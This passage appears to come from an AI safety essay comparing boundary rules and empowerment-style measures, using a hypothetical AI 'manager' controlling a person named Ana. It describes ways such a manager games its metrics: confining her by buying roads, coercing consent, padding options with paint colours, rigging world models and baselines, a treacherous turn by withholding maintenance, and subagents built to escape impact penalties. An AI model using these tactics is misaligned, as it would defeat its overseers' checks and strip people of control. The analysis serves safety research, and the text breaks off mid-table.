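With eight plans, her shortfall today is ⅛. If the manager leaves plan 8 open, her shortfall may jump to 1, so the expected total exceeds the limit for any p above zero. If it blocks plan 8 permanently, her shortfall is 1/7 every year, which also exceeds the limit. The limit therefore forbids both actions, and the paper warns that constraints on long-term power may be impossible to satisfy.

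Suppose the manager can also offer Ana a ninth, reversible plan. Blocking plan 8 then leaves her with eight plans and satisfies the constraint exactly. Leaving plan 8 open satisfies the constraint only if her chance of taking it is below about one in 6,000 a year (with γ = 0.99). The constraint removes the manager's incentive to keep adding options, but whether the manager satisfies it still depends on what Ana does with the options she has.

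The other repair is to exempt losses that the person causes herself. The manager would then have no reason to stop Ana from signing up for plan 8. But if the exemption is taken literally and having her out of the way served the manager's goal, it could talk her into plan 8 without penalty, because the loss of 3 bits would count as her own doing.

An inaction baseline closes most of that gap by exempting only what would have happened without the manager, just as it removed the incentive to take sushi away from a diner. If the manager's persuasion raises the probability that Ana takes plan 8 from 5% to 60%, the manager is responsible for 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 bits. If she would have taken it anyway, the manager is responsible for none. Non-obstruction gives a similar result. It forbids blocking plan 8, as long as the goal the plan serves is on the list, because blocking it makes Ana worse at achieving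 that goal than she would be without the manager.

This repair seems much better, but it has two weaknesses. The manager gets the same 1.65-bit penalty if it changed her mind by honestly answering a sincere question, so it may avoid saying anything good about plan 8. It also has no reason to correct her if she signs up wrongly believing that she can change her mind next year. She would have made that mistake without the manager, so the loss is exempt from the penalty.

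### What a boundary rule permits

A boundary rule lets Ana take plan 8 without any calculation, because signing the form is her own action and crosses no one's boundary. Holding her hand back would cross hers, however many bits it saved and whether she was 1% or 100% likely to sign. The manager can't justify stopping her by citing her interests next year, because the rule protects Ana as she is now.

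A boundary rule also lets the manager stand by. If Ana wrongly thinks that plan 8 is reversible, the manager could warn her without crossing her boundary, since the warning would reach her through her ears, but the rule also allows it to stay silent. In Mill's example of the damaged bridge, a strict boundary rule forbids even the brief grip on the man's arm that a soft paternalist would allow. A manager that maximised his future options would seize him at once and keep holding him even if he knew about the damage and still wanted to cross.

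## Controlling a person without crossing the boundary

A manager that follows a boundary rule can't physically stop Ana from filling out the form. It can still arrange for the form to have very little effect, because her boundary covers only what she thinks, senses and does, and most of what makes a plan possible lies outside it.

### Buying the roads

Six of Ana's eight plans need roads that the town is willing to sell. The manager buys the roads, puts up gates and refuses to let her through. She has two plans left, so her empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1.

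Infiltration stays at zero. It measures only how much better an observer who already knows what Ana sees, thinks and is doing can predict her by also inspecting the environment. The gates are part of that environment, but Ana finds out about them by looking, and what she sees leads her to change her mind and tick a different box. Inspecting the gates therefore doesn't improve the observer's prediction. Critch's description error doesn't rise either. His decision rule gives the probabilities of Ana's next thoughts and actions, not of where those actions lead, so the rule that described her when she had eight plans describes her equally well when she has two.

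Davidad's version does treat some confinement as a boundary violation, because it starts from an abstract model of how people typically live. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a reader asked him about encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside. Davidad thought this would probably pierce the boundary, because his model predicts that a typical person can walk from one nearby street to another, and the concrete makes that prediction fail. But if the person is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete causes no further prediction error, so it doesn't count as a violation.

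That verdict depends on what people can normally do, so davidad's definition includes a small part of a capacity measure. That part doesn't protect Ana's plans, because she can still walk round the block when the roads out of town are gated. The exception for prisoners also makes the order of events matter, because a manager that first confines Ana by permitted means can then pour the concrete without crossing the boundary.

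Empowerment has a similar gap at short horizons. A prisoner with no way out has 0 bits of influence over where she will be next week, so enclosing her in concrete can't lower that. If the horizon extends past her release date, the concrete does lower her empowerment, because it takes away whatever she could have done once free.

The same reader asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would cross the boundary, and davidad answered that it almost surely would not. A commenter suggested extending the boundary to a person's property. The reply was that food sources usually belong to a farmer. Ana never owned the roads either, so a property rule would not protect her plans, though it would protect the manager's gates.

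Another commenter doubted that any extension could work. They argued that a narrow definition leaves easily described ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing their boundary, while a definition wide enough to prevent this makes people's boundaries overlap constantly, so that they have to rely on implied consent instead of the boundary. Someone fairly objected that this was an assertion, not a proof about every possible definition. But the roads illustrate the overlap well. If they lie inside Ana's boundary because her plans need them, they lie inside Ben's too, and neither could dig one up to repair it without crossing the other's boundary.

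Capacity measures applied to Ana detect this control. Her empowerment drops by 2 bits, her option set loses six particular outcomes, and the manager fails non-obstruction for every goal that only those six plans could serve.

### Withholding help

The manager could also have stopped repairing the roads. When the reader asked about someone who has a cure and lets another person die without it, davidad said this was "definitely not" a boundary crossing, because failing to do good has no counterfactual impact. Someone then asked whether this still holds if the disease itself is about to cross the patient's boundary.

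The answer depends on whether the manager must only avoid crossing Ana's boundary or must also defend it against everything else. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad's favourite target for AI in January 2023 was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". A manager with that duty might have to give Ana an antiviral drug, but it still wouldn't have to repair roads for her, because a pothole doesn't cross her boundary.

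A comment on the compilation describes an extreme case of harm by omission. An AI automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run their civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive, so they die. The commenter calls this an evil, treacherous turn that nevertheless respects everyone's boundaries. People could have accepted the automation freely and lost their skills through disuse, and the AI caused their deaths only by stopping maintenance.

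One reply was that an AI that had agreed to support people would be a thief if it broke the agreement. A promise gives someone something to plan around, and breaking the promise takes it away. This argument applies only if the AI made a promise, and a careful manager never has to make one. The person who replied also wondered whether the theory would have to minimise the total number of violations, and disliked how close that came to utilitarianism.

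Davidad's remedy is to add a few constructive goals to the prohibitions, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. That would keep people alive but do little for their control over their lives, since Ana could have excellent water and still have no usable road.

Critch's definition includes a related idea, though he doesn't make it a duty. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a living system survives only if its surroundings are "sufficiently hospitable", meaning that they don't end the decision rule that describes it. Starvation would end Ana's decision rule, but being stuck in town would not, because she would go on making decisions there.

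The baseline determines whether a capacity measure detects the omission. Suppose the town could keep four of Ana's plans going before the manager arrived. With the manager's upkeep, she has eight. By the time the manager stops, nobody else can repair anything, so she is left with one.

| What the result is compared with | Ana's plans in the comparison | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| The day before the manager stopped | 8 | 3 bits |
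| The day it arrived | 4 | 2 bits |
| A world in which it never acted and people kept their skills | 4 | 2 bits |
| A world in which it skips only its latest action | 1 | 0 bits |

The last baseline worked best in Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the sushi and the vase, but here it misses the entire loss, because the manager's latest action was to do nothing. Non-obstruction has the same weakness if someone applies it late. Before the automation, a manager that plans to take over and then stop fails the test, because Ana would end up worse off than without the manager. Once the skills are gone, a manager that does nothing passes, because she is no worse off than if it were switched off.

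### Arranging her consent

After buying the roads, the manager offers to open all six gates if Ana accepts an implant in her arm. Each January, the implant will have a 50% chance of making her hand tick plan 1, whatever she has decided. If she refuses, she keeps her two plans. She thinks it over and signs.

If Ana is equally likely to decide on any plan, the implant causes 7/8, or about 0.88, bits of infiltration a year, because in the other eighth of cases she would have ticked plan 1 anyway. The formula therefore counts the crossing. But any workable rule has to let surgeons operate, so it must exempt crossings where people open the boundary themselves. Ana did so by signing, and the manager did not interfere with the decision rule that led her to sign. The purchase of the roads put her under pressure, but it crossed no boundary.

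Measured from her decision to her outcome, her empowerment with the implant is

$$\left(1+\tfrac12\log_2 7\right) - 1 \approx 1.40 \text{ bits},$$

where the bracket is the uncertainty about her outcome when she chooses evenly among plans 2 to 8, and the 1 is what remains once her decision is known. Compared with the day before she signed, the implant is a gain of 0.40 bits. Compared with the time before the manager bought the roads, it is a loss of 1.60. A manager that measures from the recent past could therefore create a shortage, sell the remedy and count the sale as help.

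A possible test for such offers comes from davidad, who thought that giving someone free food was probably not a crossing, provided that the person has the typical amount of control over whether to accept it. Ana arguably has less. But people often accept jobs and operations because the alternatives are bad, so someone would have to decide how much pressure is typical. A commenter on the compilation agrees that consent does not always excuse a crossing, but offers no criterion.

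The cell that lets in a virus as it lets in nutrients raises the same problem, though no contract is involved. Critch's definition may offer a way to distinguish the virus from the nutrients. A decision rule describes a system well over a period only if the system's own choices don't make the description inaccurate later. The cell still works as before after it lets in a nutrient, but not after it lets in a virus that takes over its machinery. By this test the implant resembles the virus, because the description "she ticks what she decided" becomes false in about 44% of years.

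The manager can get around this too. Instead of using an implant, it can ask Ana to promise to tick plan 1 whenever a coin lands heads. She then ticks the plan herself, and if keeping promises was always part of her decision rule, nothing has crossed her boundary or changed the rule. Her empowerment even returns to 3 bits, because she could break her promise.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains how a peaceful bargain can leave the weaker party badly off. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the talks failed. When the stronger party can make failure harmful to the weaker one, that guaranteed minimum can be less than the weaker party had before the two met.

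In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. If people's share is x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything at s = 1, for a payoff of about 0.63. Take an AI that doesn't care about people but makes resources four times as productive. People then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that:

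- the AI could do 80% as well with no human contribution, so it won't give up more than 20% of the resources;
- people need at least 10% to keep supplying what it still uses;
- a breakdown would cost people half of what they had before AI, leaving them with 0.32.

Any deal that both sides prefer to a breakdown gives people between 10% and 20% of the resources and a payoff between 0.33 and 0.55. They are right to accept such a deal, even though it leaves them worse off than if the AI had never existed.

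The manager in Ana's town wishes her well, unlike the AI in this calculation. Mohseni finds that an AI that cares enough about people can keep them above their old level. But the manager's goodwill concerns how Ana's life goes, and the manager may still bargain as hard as an indifferent AI over who runs her life.

### Moving the line

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on where Ana ends and her surroundings begin. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that the boundary of a mind is nested and can extend past the skin to items in the environment. Lakin also concedes in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* that it isn't clear how to specify the environment in advance.

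Say Ana makes up her mind in December, writes the number of her plan in her phone, and relies on the note in January. The manager tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, changes the number to 1. The influence travels along this path:

$$\text{manager}\to\text{phone}\to\text{eyes}\to\text{intention}\to\text{hand}\to\text{form}$$

If the phone is part of the environment, the manager has edited an object, and Ana takes in the edit through her eyes like any other text. But if it is part of her memory, the manager has changed her inner states directly from the environment.

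A prosthetic hand raises the question on the side of action. Suppose the manager reprogrammes it to tick plan 1 half the time, as the implant did:

$$\text{intention}\to\text{nerve signal}\to\text{prosthetic hand}\to\text{form},\qquad \text{manager}\to\text{prosthetic hand}$$

The manager has interfered with Ana's action if her hand is part of her, but not if it is a tool, because then her action ended with the nerve signal, which nobody interfered with.

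| What the manager alters | Where the line puts it | Infiltration | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Outside Ana | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Phone | Inside Ana | 0.88 bits | 3 bits |
| Prosthetic hand | Outside Ana | 0 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Prosthetic hand | Inside Ana | 0.88 bits | 3 bits |

Empowerment also depends on where the line is drawn, because somebody has to decide what counts as an action. If the hand is inside the line, each of its movements still leads reliably to its own outcome, so the score stays at 3 bits. Wherever the line falls, exactly one of the two measures detects the tampering with the hand. Empowerment never detects the tampering with the phone, since Ana could still tick any box. But her goal-based power would fall to about 1.46 bits (with ζ = 2) if the model includes her reliance on the note.

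The boundary can also surround a group rather than one person. A commenter on davidad's verdicts argues that friendships, companies and cities have their own boundaries. If the manager is part of the town and its task is to protect the town's boundary, nothing it does to Ana crosses that boundary.

Davidad's reliance on typical people allows what counts as normal to shift slowly. If 95% of residents can now get to the next street unaided, then under a model fitted to them, someone who can't is a 5% event, or log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits of surprise. After twenty years of riding in the manager's cars, perhaps only 10% can still do it. Under a model fitted to the new population, the same person causes only 0.15 bits of surprise, so confinement now counts as close to normal.

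Freezing the model at today's date would stop the drift, but then harmless changes in how people live would look like errors. Individuals change as well. A comment on Critch's post asks at what age a baby acquires full boundaries, and how to describe the boundaries of someone who loses agency over years of dying. The commenter would rather ask which boundaries suit a given situation and goal than treat them as fixed beforehand. That may be sensible among equals, but it gives a lot of discretion to a manager that defines the situation.

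### A whole society handing over control

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity as a whole could lose control in small steps, which they called gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026) summarises their account in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated material changes which ideas spread. In politics, the state runs effectively but no longer gives people a real way to take part. Mohseni relates the argument that economies and states have served people until now partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes this reliance.

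This can happen without an AI bypassing anyone's senses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of small decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. Together, these decisions can weaken people's ability to set goals as well as to achieve them, perhaps irreversibly. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between this process and everyday use of AI. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone but produce work that departs from human values, a growing share of important work will depart from those values too.

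*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, finds much of this unconvincing if AI systems are well aligned. Human wages would disappear, but some people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. The likely result would be extreme concentration of power among a few people. The response considers the disempowerment of everyone by aligned AI roughly a tenth as likely as such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is less reassuring for Ana, who isn't one of the owners. A boundary rule would permit somebody to buy up everything, as it permitted the manager to buy the roads.

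The response also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and compares human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This applies the case for paternalism to everybody. It may well be right about the quality of the decisions, but it does not answer Berlin's question of who governs.

A more practical objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and act, with AI to help them. Mohseni's model suggests that people lose leverage while they wait. Their leverage comes from what the AI needs from them and from the harm they can do to it, and he assumes that both shrink in relative terms as AI becomes more capable. The response itself describes a world in which people come to prefer AI systems that play down what they are losing, so the warning might never reach most of them.

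Jedlička objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops only make things worse, as if people would not organise against their own decline. The Luddites attacked power looms in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled and may organise better. Countries with different institutions will probably also develop differently. Jedlička therefore considers a smooth, uniform decline unlikely, but grants that the direct effects of the early riots were often short-lived, and expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it.

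A capacity measure applied to one person at a time could miss most of such a change. Suppose Ana's town has 1,001 voters, and the other 1,000 are each as likely to vote yes as no. Her vote decides the result only when they tie, which happens about 2.5% of the time, so it carries at most about 0.0005 bits of information about the result. If the manager abolished elections and gave her a ninth plan for her year, she would lose those 0.0005 bits and gain 0.17 bits, more than three hundred times as much. If the manager made every resident the same offer, each would score higher, but together they would have lost all control over how their town is run.

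## Raising the measured capacity without making the person freer

Trading Ana's vote for a ninth plan raised her score because empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes, regardless of their value to her. The manager can make a similar trade with something much easier to provide than a plan.

### Sixty-four colours of paint

Suppose the manager cuts Ana's plans from eight to two and offers to paint her house any of 64 colours. She can now produce 2 × 64 = 128 different outcomes, so her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 7. Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule also ranks her new set of options higher, since 128 is more than eight.

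Goal-based power is somewhat harder to inflate, because a fallible Ana makes more mistakes when she chooses from a long menu. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, her eight plans give her 2.14 bits, while a single menu of 128 combinations of plan and colour gives her only 1.26. But under the axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, power from unrelated parts of life adds up, so the manager can raise the total by presenting the plan and the colour as separate choices. If it offers 19 paint colours, the best number for that β, she gets 0.86 bits from her two plans and 2.40 from the colours. The total of 3.26 bits is more than she got from her original eight plans.

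The choice of goals can also hide a loss. Goal-based power fully counts any goal that is certain to come true, even if Ana has no part in it. Suppose the list contains her eight plans and 56 events like "the church bell rings on Sunday". She has log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Taking away seven of her eight plans leaves log₂ 57 ≈ 5.83 bits, a drop of only 0.17. Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that a natural list is one where each possible history fulfils exactly one goal, which would prevent this padding. The 2026 paper requires only that every state fulfil at least one.

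Relative reachability gives no credit for new states, so if someone applied it to Ana's reach, the paint couldn't make up for the lost plans. The paint could still shrink the measured loss, because the penalty is an average over every state in the description. If the description covers only the outcomes of her eight plans, the loss is 6/8. If it also covers 64 colours, there are 512 states and the loss is 6/512, or about 1%. Non-obstruction is less vulnerable to this because it is assessed one goal at a time, so the manager fails for every listed goal that needed one of the six missing plans.

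The obvious remedy is to weight options by importance. If each colour counts for a sixty-fourth of a plan, two plans that each come in 64 colours count as 2 options, or 1 bit, which is sensible. But somebody has to decide that paint matters less than a year's work, and for a house painter it may not. Much of the appeal of measuring capacity was that it avoided such judgements.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers weights that come from the robot's changing beliefs about what people want. These weights make the robot more useful, but they also let a confident manager close options with little effect on measured capacity. If the manager is 90% sure that Ana wants plan 1, deleting the other seven plans lowers her measured capacity by only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. With equal weights, deleting them would lower it by all 3 bits.

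Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop relative reachability, doubts that any such measure can be both useful and free of value judgements. She expects that an agent's ability to serve random goals would mostly reflect things like the positions of air molecules. But she doesn't think full neutrality matters much, as long as choosing the weights is easier than working out everything people value. This seems right for an agent that might break a vase, but it is less comforting for Ana, because a manager that favours plan 1 has a reason to judge the other plans unimportant.

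### Who describes the world

The same problem arises before anyone chooses weights, because somebody has to decide which differences between states count as differences. Let f be a rule that merges some states of a detailed description S into a coarser one. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality,

$$I(A;\,f(S)) \;\le\; I(A;\,S).$$

This holds for every way of choosing actions, so it holds for the maximum too. Merging states can lower Ana's empowerment or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

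Suppose plans 1 to 4 keep her in town and plans 5 to 8 take her away. If the manager's description records only whether she stays, her empowerment is 1 bit, and it remains 1 bit if the manager deletes three plans from each group. A manager that describes her work coarsely and her walls finely can therefore remove plans without lowering her measured empowerment, while the paint colours still count in full. The manager can also exploit the choice of horizon. If every plan begins with a month of paperwork but paint dries in a day, then at a horizon of one week her plans are worth 0 bits and the colours are worth 6.

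Goal-based power can move the other way. If the town draws Ana's outcome by lot and each of the eight outcomes is a separate goal, her power is −3 bits. If the manager merges them all into the single goal "something happens to Ana this year", her power rises to 0 bits because that goal is certain to come true, even though nothing in the town has changed.

Splitting states can also lower goal-based power without making her less free. Suppose the description also records whether it rained on the last day of her year, and the chance of rain is one half. Her eight reliable outcomes become sixteen, and she can reach each with probability one half, so her power falls from 3 bits to log₂(16 × ¼) = 2. Her empowerment stays at 3. The manager could then add one bit to her measured power by making the rain predictable, even if nobody cared about the rain.

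In 2025 Heitzig and Potham rejected treating each individual state as a goal, partly because refining the world model would cause problems for such a list of goals. By 2026 they had also noticed that a free choice of goals invites manipulation, because some goals have many more variants than others. An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* therefore returns to individual states as an alternative. This prevents anyone from padding the list of goals directly, but whoever writes the world model can still pad it indirectly.

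### Convenient models of Ana

Calculating goal-based power also requires a model of how Ana behaves. A manager that underrates her judgement can justify offering her only one or two plans, and one that overrates it can claim to have given her power she doesn't have. Suppose her true β is 3, but the manager assumes it is 6. It then offers her about 402 options and claims to have given her 6.66 bits of power. She actually picks the option she wants less than 5% of the time, and her power is about −0.13 bits, compared with 2.14 when she had eight plans. Empowerment always assumes the best about her choices, because it is the maximum over all possible ways of choosing.

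Heitzig and Potham call this kind of error "wishful thinking". In 2025 they worried mainly about the numbers that describe human behaviour. The 2026 paper extends this concern to the level of detail in the world model and the choice of possible goals, so it also covers the paint and the merged states.

Their main safeguard is soft maximisation, in which the robot usually takes the highest-scoring action but sometimes takes others in case the score is wrong. In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2 raised to the power β_r Q_r, where Q_r is the action's long-term score in bits and β_r sets how hard the robot maximises. The 2025 experiment used β_r = 5. At that value, if the paint permanently raises Ana's measured power by 4 bits, the robot prefers it to leaving her alone by odds of about 2²⁰, or a million, to one. Soft maximisation helps when the false gain is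 small, but gaming the score tends to produce large false gains.

A wrong estimate can also become true if the manager acts on it. If the manager thinks Ana chooses badly and gives her two plans, she gets little practice at choosing, and after some years the estimate may be accurate. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a robot's predictions will sometimes influence what they predict, and suggests using the model to work out what would have happened otherwise. It also suggests estimating β from observation, citing a study that classified people's mental workload from recordings of brain activity. That might reduce the error, but reading Ana's brain to measure how well she is thinking would be exfiltration under Critch's definition.

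### A baseline that sinks

Non-obstruction compares Ana's prospects with the manager on and off, so it demands less as she comes to depend on the manager.

Suppose that when the manager arrived, she had a 90% chance of crossing the hills alone, and that each year of relying on its guides cuts that chance by a tenth through disuse. After ten years it is about 31%. If someone compares her current chances with and without the manager's help each January, the manager can let her chance with help fall from 95% to 32% and still pass every time, without ever damaging her abilities on purpose.

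Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant, do not treat deskilling as a loss of empowerment in itself. This is reasonable for a definition about whether someone's beliefs, values and actions are her own, because people have always let tools take over some of their skills. But each skill Ana loses also reduces what non-obstruction requires on her behalf.

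Always comparing against a world where the manager never arrived would stop the drift. But after ten years nobody can observe that world, and the best evidence about it may be the manager's own model. That world might also be terrible for unrelated reasons. Turner pointed out that if people who left one AI off would switch on another that ruined everything, almost any result from the first AI would pass the comparison. He called that a silly baseline.

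*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compares an assistant's effect with that of a reference assistant, which can also make a restrictive manager appear to empower someone. If the reference manager opens or closes all the gates by a coin toss after Ana has chosen her plan, her choice carries half of 3 bits, or 1.5. A manager that permanently closes four of her eight roads leaves her with 2 bits, so by this comparison it has empowered her.

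One repair, making the manager assume that it may break down, does give it a reason to keep Ana independent. An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests setting the chance of this above 1 − γ at each step. Suppose Ana has sixteen plans if she relies on the manager for everything, but only one if it then fails. If she keeps up her own skills, she has eight plans with the manager and six without it. With γ = 0.99, and without extra weight for evening out power over time, the manager prefers her dependence only if it estimates its chance of permanent failure at less than about one in 1,300 a year. The suggested rate is above one in a hundred, so the manager would help her stay in practice. This works better than a comparison each January because the manager is also trying to improve the life she would have without it.

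### Subagents and offsetting

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* how an agent could escape the penalty in attainable utility preservation by building another agent.

In his gridworld, a robot wants to press a blue button, and the penalty depends on how soon it could get a red one pressed. With an inaction baseline, the robot incurs a penalty whenever it is closer to the red button than where it started, so it would have to take a long way round. Instead, it assembles a second robot from parts lying nearby and sends it down the short corridor, past the red button. The penalty stays at zero because the first robot hasn't moved.

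The trick works only if the subagent doesn't take orders. If it would obey a shout of "go south!", the robot could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would reflect that. With a stepwise baseline, the robot can avoid the penalty more completely, because doing nothing is never penalized. It programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then act freely, switches it on, and never acts again. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can get around any penalty based on what it could do in future by restricting its own future actions.

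Turner replied by changing the penalty to measure the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal. A subagent that advances that goal should then raise the penalty, and one that cancels the increase should also cancel the benefit. Armstrong described a way round this too, though Turner credits Ofer with pointing it out first. The agent can program the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, but not if it is finished late. At each step, building the subagent and pausing then look equally good, so building it carries no penalty. Turner basically agreed. He noted that the problem had survived several redesigns, and took this as some evidence that it was hard, but not that it was hopeless.

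Most of this doesn't apply when the reach being measured is Ana's. Armstrong finds that subagents help an agent exceed a limit on its own power, but don't help it avoid a penalty for becoming too weak. A rule that protects Ana sets a minimum for her power. If her roads close, her prospects fall, whether the manager closed them or a machine it built did. The robot in the gridworld could cheat because it was willing to restrict its own actions, and Ana has no reason to restrict hers to help the manager cheat. However, a minimum for Ana's power doesn't limit how much power the manager and its subagents acquire.

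Offsetting carries over more easily. Armstrong notes that building a subagent probably uses resources, so the subagent has to compensate the agent to keep the agent's measured ability at the same level. The manager can balance Ana's total in the same way. Suppose a rule penalises any change in her power, up or down, and the manager builds a bridge that doubles her plans from eight to sixteen. The manager now has a reason to close eight of them. Penalising only losses removes that reason, but if the rule measures only her total, the manager can still close the eight old plans and make up for them with the eight new ones.

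In another of Armstrong's set-ups, the subagent needs the robot's legs. The robot can give them away without a penalty if the subagent obeys it, because it can still get the red button pressed by giving an order. Similarly, the manager can close the roads to Ana and supply a driver who takes her wherever she asks. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* warns that a state can remain accessible only because other agents bring it about, and argues that empowerment detects a loss of influence that reachability measures miss. But Ana's empowerment stays at 3 bits, because her orders still determine where she ends up. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether the driver would also obey the manager.

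### Options that someone else can close

Suppose the manager owns every road and gate. It could close any of Ana's eight plans tomorrow without giving a reason, but it is fond of her and always leaves all eight open.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom addresses this case. He called freedom "anti-power" in 1996 and "non-domination" a year later. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, gives the standard example of a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any moment. The slave still isn't free. On this view, people are free when they hold reciprocal power over whoever governs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports broad agreement that domination is a kind of unjust and unconstrained power over other agents or the conditions in which they act.

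Ana's manager passes every test so far. Her empowerment is 3 bits, her option set is complete, and she does as well at every goal as she would without the manager. Infiltration is zero because nothing has bypassed her senses. A boundary rule would not detect a device that could move her legs as long as the manager never turned it on. These calculations all depend on what the manager does or will do, but Pettit's objection is about what it could do.

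Some defenders of negative liberty think that counting options can account for domination. According to *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, the philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter argue that a person is made unfree when options or sets of options are closed to them, which can happen without any threat. Sets matter because a master may allow each of two acts but not both. Suppose Ana can choose any of eight plans and can also decide whether to criticise the manager in public, which gives her 16 combinations, or 4 bits. If the manager would leave its critics only plan 1, she has nine combinations, or about 3.17 bits, even if she never speaks up and it never punishes anyone. Counting sets of options therefore answers Pettit when the manager would retaliate, but if the manager is so kind that it never would, Ana keeps all 4 bits.

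Adding a small probability of interference hardly changes that. If there is a 1% chance that the manager will close everything after she has chosen, her yearly 3 bits fall to 2.97. The lower figure may be a fair estimate of what she can expect, but it treats her freedom as dependent on the manager's good character, and that dependence is what Pettit objects to.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model accounts for what the manager could do only through Ana's assumption that it will do the worst it hasn't ruled out. If the manager could close any road, every plan looks equally hopeless to her, so she picks at random and has −3 bits. If it binds itself to keep the roads open, she has 3 bits. The score still uses what the manager will actually do. In the 2026 paper, people can learn from a robot's past behaviour, so after twenty years of open roads, a sensible Ana would trust the manager and choose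 the plan she wanted. She would then have 3 bits with or without a binding promise.

A more direct repair is to take the worst case in the score:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{p(a)}\; I(A;\,S\mid\pi).$$

Here Π contains every policy that the manager could still follow.

| Who can close the roads | Empowerment given what they will do | Empowerment in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
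| The manager, with no limits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| The manager, bound to keep six plans open | 3 bits | 2.58 bits |
| The manager, bound to keep all eight open | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Two independent owners with four roads each, if at most one turns hostile | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The worst-case score distinguishes the kind master from a manager that can't interfere, and it is higher when control is divided among several owners. But it depends on Π. If Π contains everything physically possible, Ana scores zero everywhere, because her neighbours could also gang up and block her door. One critic of Pettit argues that his theory likewise implies that citizens are always unfree. If Π is narrower, somebody has to decide which promises, courts and locks really bind the manager. A binding promise can also do harm, since a manager that can never close a road can't close it before a landslide. The promise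 would need an exception for emergencies, and somebody other than the manager would have to judge when one exists.

Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligent AI would dominate people, however kind it was, as long as it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. He compares them to the pets of kind owners. The worst-case score supports the same conclusion if the AI is capable enough to get out of any promise it makes. Its promises then remove no policies from Π, so Ana stays at 0 bits. A less capable manager can raise her score, but only if somebody it cannot overrule enforces its promises. On Pettit's view, Ana also needs a share in controlling that enforcer, or the enforcer will dominate her instead.

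## Combining a boundary rule with a guarantee of options

A boundary rule forbids the manager to move Ana's legs but lets it close every road out of town. A guarantee of options keeps the roads open, but some versions would require the manager to hold her back from plan 8. Each rules out some actions that the other allows, so it makes sense to try imposing both. The two can then conflict, and what happens to Ana depends on how they are combined.

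### Three structures

The simplest structure gives the manager some other aim, such as carrying out Ana's requests, and treats both protections as limits on it:

$$\max_\pi\ \text{Help}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Cross}(\pi)\le\varepsilon,\qquad V_g(\pi)\ge f_g\ \text{ for every plan } g.$$

Cross is the infiltration the manager causes without Ana's permission, and ε is the small leakage any workable rule must allow. V_g is the chance that plan g succeeds if she tries it, and f_g is a floor under that chance. The manager may do anything within these limits. The floor also imposes duties that a boundary rule does not. If a landslide blocks the road for plan 4, the manager must clear it.

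Sometimes no policy meets every limit. Suppose Ana has a tumour that will soon make all eight plans impossible, and she refuses an operation. The floor requires the manager to operate and the boundary forbids it, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority. If the boundary does, the floor can instead require the manager to offer help. V_g then covers what Ana could achieve if she accepted the help available, and the manager satisfies the floor by keeping a surgeon ready. The floor still adds protection, because a boundary rule alone would let the manager withhold a cure. This works less well if Ana is unconscious, because the manager would then need instructions she gave earlier or would have to guess.

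A strict order of priorities avoids the deadlock because the manager compares policies on the most important quantity and uses the next one only to break ties. But measured quantities rarely tie. If repairing the roads puts a little dust in Ana's lungs, causing 0.001 bits of infiltration, and abandoning them causes none, a manager that ranks crossings first abandons the roads. To fix this, the manager could treat all crossings below some threshold as equal, which brings the strict order close to the first structure.

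The manager can also use capacity only as an alarm. It does what Ana asks and stays outside her boundary. Before each act, it checks whether the act would make any of her plans less likely to succeed than under a baseline, and if so, it stops and asks her. It gets no credit for gains in her capacity, so it has no reason to offer her 64 colours of paint or to save her from plan 8. It also has no duty to help with problems it didn't cause.

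| Structure | What the manager must do | Ana refuses to leave a flooding house | Ana wants her tumour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
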